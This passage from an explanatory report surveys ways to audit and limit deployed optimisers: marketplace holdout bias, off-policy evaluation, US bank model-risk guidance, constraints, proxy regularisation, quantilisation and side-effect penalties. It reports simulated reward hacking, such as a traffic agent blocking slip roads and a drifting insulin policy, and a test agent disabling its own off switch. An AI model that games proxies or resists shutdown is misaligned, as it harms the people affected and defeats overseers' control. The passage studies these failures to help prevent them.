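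### Audits from outside

The three research teams that studied Twitter and X worked without the company's cooperation. They paid volunteers and used browser extensions to collect posts. Outside audits like these are most useful for finding side effects, which an operator has little reason to look for.

However, outsiders are limited by their access to the system. Gauthier and colleagues could run an experiment because X let users choose between two feeds, though about 15% of participants did not report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time. Tenants can't switch off their landlord's software, and patients can't see their risk scores. Auditing these systems usually requires a cooperative operator, or a court or regulator that can demand the data.

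### Holdouts in a shared market

A holdout works only if the system doesn't affect the people in it. In a market, customers can move between treated and untreated sellers, so a change to one group affects the other.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured interference bias at the lodging site Airbnb. The company raised guest fees for some long-standing hosts and lowered them for others. Guests could avoid a high-fee listing by booking a similar one with a low fee, which would exaggerate the gap between the two groups.

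Holtz and colleagues used search records to sort listings into clusters that the same guests tended to view. In a quarter of the clusters, they assigned fees separately to each listing. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same treatment, so guests switched less between the groups. Assigning fees by listing, the ordinary design, showed a loss of 0.207 bookings per listing, in units scaled to protect Airbnb's data. They estimate that 32.6% of this came from interference between the groups, which leaves a real loss of about 0.14.

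A repeat experiment used the same method to test an update to Airbnb's price-suggestion algorithm that raised the recommended prices on average. The ordinary test showed a significant loss of bookings, but the cluster test did not. Interference may have accounted for 54% of the loss measured in the ordinary test, though the experiment was too small to confirm this. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an auction experiment in which interference made the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

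Comparing a system's users with non-users can hide harm when the system also affects the non-users. Suppose all the landlords in a city charge $1,000, and half of them adopt software that raises their rents to $1,100. Tenants look elsewhere, and the other landlords find that they can charge $1,080. A comparison of the two groups shows a difference of only $20, although rents have risen by at least $80 everywhere. An investigator would have to compare cities that have the software with cities that don't. There are far fewer cities than buildings to compare, so small effects are harder to detect.

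Online marketplaces can assign the treatment to buyers instead of sellers. Li and Zhao (2021) show in *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* that the less biased choice depends on whether supply or demand is scarcer. Another design randomises both buyers and sellers. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) proves that, for small effects, the standard estimate from this design is too high and the paper's corrected estimate is too low, so the true effect lies between them if the paper's market model holds.

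### Testing a new policy on old records

An operator that finds a fault will want to know whether a different policy would do better before trying it on people. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the running system's logs. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the usual formula:

estimated reward = (1/n) × sum over decisions of [π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)] × r

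For each of the n logged decisions, x is the situation, y the action taken and r the reward. π₀(y | x) is the probability that the old policy would choose that action, and π(y | x) is the probability that the new one would. An action counts double if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose it.

For example, a news site showed each of 1,000 similar visitors either a politics story, with probability 80%, or a sports story, with probability 20%. A new policy would show each story half the time.

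| Story | Times shown | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 800 | 40 | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 | 25 |
| Sports | 200 | 20 | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | | 75 |

The estimate for the new policy is 75 clicks per 1,000 visitors, compared with 60 under the old one, and getting it didn't require showing anyone the new version. If the old policy had shown sports only 1% of the time, each click on sports would have a weight of 50, and a few lucky clicks could change the estimate.

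The formula fails if the old policy never showed sports. The log then contains no sports clicks, so the formula counts the new policy's sports clicks as zero. If politics got 5 clicks per 100 views, the estimate would be only 25 clicks per 1,000 visitors, and the site would wrongly reject the new policy.

When rewards are negative, the same gap makes untried actions look perfect. The cloud controller described earlier logs downtime as a negative reward. If it had never waited nine minutes before rebooting a machine, a policy that always did so would get an estimated reward of zero, meaning no downtime. More data wouldn't help. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy picks untried actions at least 60% of the time, the method may choose it even with unlimited records.

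Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle actions the system has not tried. The operator can forbid these actions, which is safe but may rule out the best one. The operator can also estimate their rewards from similar cases, which works only as well as the estimates. The third option, which they found particularly effective, is to limit how often a new policy may choose untried actions.

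Systems that always make the same choice in the same situation are the hardest to evaluate. A site that always lists three products in one order produces no direct evidence about the other five orders. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reduces the resulting error by weighting clicks instead of whole rankings. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases near the point where a fixed rule switches from one action to another, like comparing patients just above and just below a hospital's cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem by building in random choices from the start.

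Off-policy evaluation can't reveal a side effect that nobody logged. The basic formula also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's result, so in a shared market it has the same weakness as an ordinary holdout.

### Guidance for American banks

Banks have had official guidance on many of these checks since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

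The new guidance says that a bank should generally validate a model before first using it. Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare its outputs with what happened, and consider changing the model if errors persist.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they check whether it still works as products, customers and markets change.

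Reviewers should have enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a bad model changed. The same principles apply to software from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps its code secret.

The guidance is not compulsory. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

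Orrick also notes that the new version leaves out detailed advice on early-warning measures, testing forecasts against past results and analysing cases where staff override a model. The new version also puts less weight on keeping reviewers organisationally separate from developers. Shorter guidance may suit a small bank with simple models, but the advice on overrides addressed a real danger, as the dispute over Zillow's alleged 7% add-on shows. A firm that records each price before and after an override can later tell which price was wrong.

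The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are the bank's losses and mistakes. A model that harms borrowers without costing the bank anything could therefore pass review, unless it breaks some other law. Simple fixed rules don't count as models, so a flat percentage added to every price might not be reviewed.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose their own controls. It says that the agencies plan to request information about how banks use these systems. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework did not suit language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It predicts that bank examiners will still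 ask how a bank tests its AI agents, and warns that one agent's mistake can spread when other agents use its output.

The agencies have a reasonable case for not applying every old test to a language model, because its inputs can't be sorted into a few bins. But outcomes analysis can still be applied, since a lender can compare predicted with actual defaults whatever kind of system made the prediction. The current guidance stops covering a lending decision when the bank replaces its scorecard with a language model, even though the decision is the same.

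## Limiting the harm an optimiser can do

Monitoring reveals a failure only after the system has done some harm. An operator can also limit harm in advance by changing how the optimiser searches or by restricting how much it can affect. Researchers have tested most of the newer search methods only in simulations.

### Constraints and their price

A constraint tells the optimiser to maximise reward while keeping a measured cost at or below a limit, d:

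maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the average total reward under policy π, and J_C is the average total cost. If engineers can list the forbidden actions in advance, as they did for many cooling settings, the optimiser can simply skip them. When the cost depends on what happens later, the usual method puts reward and cost into one formula, called the Lagrangian:

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

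The multiplier λ sets how heavily the formula penalises the cost. The system finds the policy that maximises the formula, then raises λ if that policy's cost is above the limit or lowers λ (never below zero) if it is below it, and repeats the process.

The app from the start of the report earns £10n from every hundred users by sending each of them n notifications a week. If the company receives n² complaints and sets a limit of 16, the formula is 10n − λ(n² − 16), which is highest when n = 5/λ.

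| Price per complaint (λ) | Notifications chosen | Complaints | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 10 | 100 | Raise λ |
| £1.00 | 5 | 25 | Raise λ |
| £1.25 | 4 | 16 | Stop |
| £2.00 | 2.5 | 6.25 | Lower λ |

The final price means that allowing one more complaint would bring in about £1.25 of extra visits. In the original example, annoyance cost the company £n², or £1 per complaint, so the limit is slightly too tight. Raising it to 25 would lower the price to £1 and lead to five notifications, which is the best number.

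A limit on average harm can hide serious harm to a few people, and the system may exceed the limit during training while λ is still rising. The bigger weakness is that someone has to measure the harm. If annoyed users delete the app without complaining, complaints stay at zero, λ falls to zero and the system sends as many notifications as it can. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the general point that constraints replace the problem of writing a good objective with that of writing a good list of constraints.

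### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a method that starts from a "base policy", an existing way of doing the job that people find acceptable, and doesn't require a list of harms. A proxy usually looks sensible because it tracks the true goal under that policy, so they define a proxy as a measure that correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

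In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is based on average speed. The two are correlated when the cars drive as humans do. But a system trained on the proxy learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely and average speed rose, while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

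Human drivers almost never do this, which suggests a remedy: penalise the system for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance between the two policies with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum over situations and actions of (new share² ÷ old share) − 1

They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the base policy takes some unusual action 1% of the time. The table compares two new policies that take it more often.

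| Use of the unusual action | χ² | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.8 | At least 0.32 |
| 50% | 24.25 | 2.5 | None (could fall by 0.57) |

The second policy scores three times as high on the proxy, but it relies so heavily on behaviour the base policy rarely shows that the correlation observed under the base policy doesn't guarantee any real improvement.

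Developers who train chatbots on human feedback already use a penalty like this, but they usually measure distance with the KL divergence, which grows more slowly as a policy moves further from familiar behaviour. They also compare only the actions chosen in each situation, which can miss a gradual drift. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, yet the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also compare how often each policy reaches each situation.

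They tested both approaches in five simulations. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Close in actions (KL) | Close in situations and actions (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
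| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone always did worse than the base policy. Optimising it while staying close to the base policy, in both the situations reached and the actions taken, always did better than the base policy. This approach achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns.

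These tests are more demanding than a toy grid (the insulin simulator is based on one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration), but they are still simulations. The results also show each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. An operator who could measure the true reward well enough to do this would have less need for a proxy.

The method also depends on having a base policy worth staying close to. A hospital that has always ranked patients by cost would get a new system that stays close to ranking by cost. χ² is also infinite for any policy that takes an action the base policy never takes. The notification company had only sent one to four messages a week, so this method would have stopped it from sending twelve, but also from finding out that five was best.

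### Preparing for the worst proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but make a more pessimistic assumption. The true reward could be any function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, so they train the system to do as well as possible against the worst of these functions. They solve for that worst function exactly, which leaves one quantity to maximise:

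r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the gain in the proxy, in standard deviations. Subtracting P² reduces the penalty for changes that directly raise the proxy. In the first row of the unusual-action table, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.32 to 0.39.

Liu and colleagues compared this robust method with Laidlaw's in versions of the same five simulations. The worst-case columns give the lowest average reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Rewards are in standard deviations, with the base policy at zero. These figures exclude situations the base policy never reached.

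| Simulation | True reward: base | True reward: Laidlaw | True reward: robust | Worst case: Laidlaw | Worst case: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands for true reward) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

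The robust method earned more true reward than the base policy in all five simulations, while Laidlaw's method fell slightly below the base policy in the pandemic simulation. But Laidlaw's method earned more true reward than the robust method in three of the five. The robust method also had better worst cases, which is less surprising because it was trained to improve them. Every worst case was negative, so even the robust method could not guarantee doing as well as the base policy.

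A second version of the method gives a stronger guarantee if engineers know which features make up the true reward, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, but not how much each one matters. Its worst case was positive in the traffic and pandemic simulations (0.20 and 0.65), but both figures turned negative when the true reward could include a feature that had been missing from training. Like a constraint, the guarantee therefore covers only harms that somebody has thought of.

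Both methods also need a value for r, which nobody knows without measuring the true reward. When Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, the robust method beat the base policy at only two in the traffic simulation, three in the pandemic simulation and five in the tomato simulation. Their rule for picking r, which doesn't use the true reward, found a workable value each time, but they acknowledge it has no firm basis. Laidlaw's method was also sensitive to this choice, and it never beat the base policy in the tomato simulation at the nine corresponding settings. The most reliable way to estimate r is to measure the true goal in a sample of cases, as the health-care researchers did by counting illnesses.

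### Choosing at random among good actions

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also relies on a trusted policy but is much simpler. The system ranks the actions that policy might take by their proxy scores, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the trusted policy would choose it. No action is then more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted policy, so the average harm from a decision is at most 1/q times what that policy would cause.

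Suppose the trusted policy is equally likely to pick any of 1,000 actions. One of them would cost outsiders £100,000, but a fault in the proxy gives it the highest score.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of the disaster | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (trusted policy) | 0.1% | £100 |
| 10% | 1% | £1,000 |
| 1% | 10% | £10,000 |
| Best action only | 100% | £100,000 |

Quantilisation limits the risk of disaster even if the operator doesn't know which action is disastrous, or that one exists. But the limit applies to each decision separately, so a system that keeps the top 10% of actions and chooses afresh 1,000 times is almost certain to cause the disaster at least once. Quantilisation therefore suits a few large decisions better than the thousands of small ones that most deployed optimisers make. Laidlaw and colleagues list it as an alternative to their method but did not test it.

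### Pessimism where data are thin

An optimiser that compares many uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high. This is another case of the winner's curse, with options in place of bidders. Suppose a shop is choosing among 100 pricing rules, each worth £5 a sale, and the shop's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 80p. On average, the rule with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about £7 a sale.

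A pessimistic optimiser subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each option's estimated value before choosing. Suppose a shop's current rule earns an estimated £5.00 a sale, with a standard error of 5p, and a barely tested rule earns an estimated £5.60, with a standard error of 80p. Subtracting one standard error gives scores of £4.95 and £4.80, so the shop keeps its current rule. The cooling controller in Trane's buildings used this kind of margin.

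Pessimism protects against errors in predicting the proxy, but it doesn't help when the proxy itself is wrong. The health-care software had plenty of data and predicted costs accurately, so a margin for uncertainty would have changed little. A pessimistic system also avoids the options with the most uncertain outcomes, so it gathers no evidence on whether they are better unless the operator sets aside some decisions for experiments.

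The system must also detect unfamiliar situations. Laidlaw's method uses a neural network trained to distinguish the base policy's records from the new policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too little, and the resulting policy still entered situations the base policy had never reached. Training the network for longer made this much less common in the traffic simulation. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, the network flagged no such situations, which may mean that there were none or that it missed them.

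### Penalties for side effects

Some researchers have tried to penalise side effects without specifying each one. The system receives its ordinary reward minus β times a measure of how far its actions have moved the world from a baseline, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer this to a ban on irreversible changes, because a robot told to make an omelette has to break eggs. A large enough reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them, but a small saving of time can't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

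Their measure, relative reachability, counts the options that an action destroys:

d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline to x) − R(current state to x), 0)

R is 1 if the system can reach state x and 0 if it can't, or a value in between if states that take longer to reach count for less. Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken, which gives eight possible states. While all three are whole, a robot can reach all eight states. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the penalty, which is the share of states it can no longer reach, is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking all three leaves one reachable state and a penalty of 7/8. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can restore the original state, would give the maximum penalty for the first vase and add nothing for the other two.

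The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure of impact. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, such a system took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the system never acted, the system may reverse the good it has done. A system rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the system had not acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but the comparison must include delayed effects.

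*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures what the system could still achieve instead of which states it could reach. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system a set of extra goals, which can be random, and calculates how well the system could do on each goal after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is λ times the total change between the two across all the goals, divided by the total value after doing nothing.

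Suppose a robot can push a crate into a corner, where it will stick, or take a longer route and push it aside.

| Extra goal | Value after doing nothing | After pushing into corner | After pushing aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Total change | | 9 | 1 |
| Penalty if λ = 0.67 | | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The robot will take the longer route unless doing so lowers its reward by more than about 0.22. The method penalises the improvement in the robot's ability to achieve goal C just as it would a loss. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise improvements because a system that stops people from switching it off also becomes better able to achieve most goals.

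Five random goals were enough to prevent the crate accident in a small grid world, apparently because destroying things interferes with many different goals. But an agent using the simplest version of the method still disabled its own off switch, because that version looked only one step ahead.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which living cells spread and die by fixed rules. The system earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured side effects by the damage to green cells, which did not affect the reward. The table compares this system with one trained without the penalty.

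| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells (easy) | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Create cells, with more green cells to avoid | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |

The experiments used a single extra goal, which the system derived from images of the game without being told what mattered. In another set of runs on the easy task, the system with the attainable-utility penalty earned 98% of the ordinary system's reward with just over half the side effects. A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state prevented more damage in two of the static tasks, but in the task with randomly appearing cells, the system trained with it usually earned no reward. When the attainable-utility penalty was too strong, the system stopped moving.

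### Why the penalties are hard to use in markets

Both penalties measure the system's own future options. Rent-setting software can raise a rent today and lower it tomorrow, so the rise hardly reduces its options and would incur only a small penalty. But a tenant who has moved out because of the rise can't undo its effects so easily. An engineer could add tenants' and rivals' interests to the calculation, but would then have to decide whose losses count. A penalty for reducing rivals' profits would discourage price cuts, which are how competition helps buyers.

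"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the system has an action equivalent to being switched off for one step. For software that sets a landlord's rents, that might mean keeping yesterday's rent, which the software may also have set. If it raises rents by 1% a month for two years, they end up 27% higher, but each rise is compared with a rent that already includes the earlier rises.

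*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a baseline closer to what a tenant would care about, the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. Anything below that is harmful. To measure how harmful, the paper adds a much lower reference point, the value of a world that develops without any relation to what people want. A result is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards that point, so a broken vase barely counts. The definition clarifies what to measure but doesn't give a company a way to calculate it. The nearest practical equivalent is a comparison with similar cities that don't use the software.

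### Caps on volume and speed

An operator can also limit how much the optimiser controls without changing how it works. A cap on volume works even if nobody knows what is wrong with the system, because the total loss can't exceed the number of transactions multiplied by the loss on each. In its last full quarter of buying, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. If it had bought only as many as it sold, the same average write-down would have come to roughly $95 million instead of $304 million.

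A cap on the speed of change gives people time to react but doesn't limit the total change. Four increases in a row at RealPage's default weekly limit of 8% for automatic acceptance would raise a rent by 36%. A weekly cap therefore needs to go with a cap on the total change since a person last reviewed the price.

Caps also cost money when the system is right, because a company that limits its purchases will miss good houses as well as bad ones. A company that pays its managers for growth will be tempted to raise the cap when growth looks easiest.

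### Staged release and human approval

In a staged release, the operator gives a new system a small share of decisions, checks the results and then increases that share, as the Chinese data centre did with its cooling controller. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign, so good results in training cannot replace these checks.

Small trials often miss rare harms. If one decision in 10,000 causes serious damage, a trial of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would require about 30,000 decisions. Some harms also appear only once a system is widely used. A pilot of pricing software at one German petrol station would have looked harmless, because margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted it.

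Human approval works best when decisions are few, slow and large. Someone who spends one minute on each decision can review 480 in an eight-hour day, while Knight Capital's order router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. For a fast system, people can instead approve the policy, the limits and any unusually large action. Reviewers also need the freedom to refuse and information that the optimiser lacks.

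### Halts and rollback

An automatic halt limits the loss to roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time taken to notice it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a halt after the first minute could have prevented most of the loss. Halts help less when evidence arrives slowly. A lender that waits a year for defaults will have made a year's worth of bad loans before the halt is triggered. The operator must also decide what happens while the system is stopped.

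Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the software. The operator has to test that version under current conditions, because old code can be dangerous too. Knight's engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from servers that were working. Rollback also doesn't undo what the system has already changed, such as the accounts that X's algorithm led people to follow. An operator should therefore be more cautious about actions with lasting effects, even if the software is easy to replace.

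### Can anyone know where to stop?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. As in the earlier model of Goodhart's law, the outcome depends on the proxy's rare large errors. Developers can't calculate how common these errors are, because they can't write down the true goal as a formula. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers must limit optimisation on principle, by stopping training early or using less capable models.

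They argue that severe failure is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but this is a judgement they have not proved, because the mathematical results they rely on cover only particular statistical distributions. The claim applies less well to narrow optimisers, whose operators can often measure something close to the true goal. For example, Zillow could check resale prices, and a hospital can count illnesses.

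The argument is right that the proxy alone won't reveal the turning point. But a notification company that tracked true value could have estimated it from the falling gains. Each extra message had added less value than the one before (£7, £5, then £3 per hundred users). If that pattern continued, the fifth message would add £1 and the sixth would lose £1, which correctly puts the best number at five. Because the pattern might have broken, the company should have tried five, measured the result, and then tried six. The sixth message would have cost it £1 per hundred users.

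This approach works when harm shows up quickly and the operator can reverse it. When harm is slow or permanent, the operator needs a margin of safety. This is a difficulty for the argument of Maier and colleagues, because the operator can't tell how early to act if nobody knows where the turning point is. A trusted policy at least gives the operator a known place to start.

The costs of stopping too soon and too late are often unequal. Stopping at four notifications would give up £1 of the best possible £25, and stopping at two would give up £9. Continuing to twelve would turn a gain of £25 into a loss of £24. A company that bears both costs has good reason to stop early, but a company whose optimiser harms only outsiders would lose performance by doing so and gain nothing from the harm it prevents. Meta, for example, adopted its limit on skewed housing adverts as part of a settlement with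 the government.
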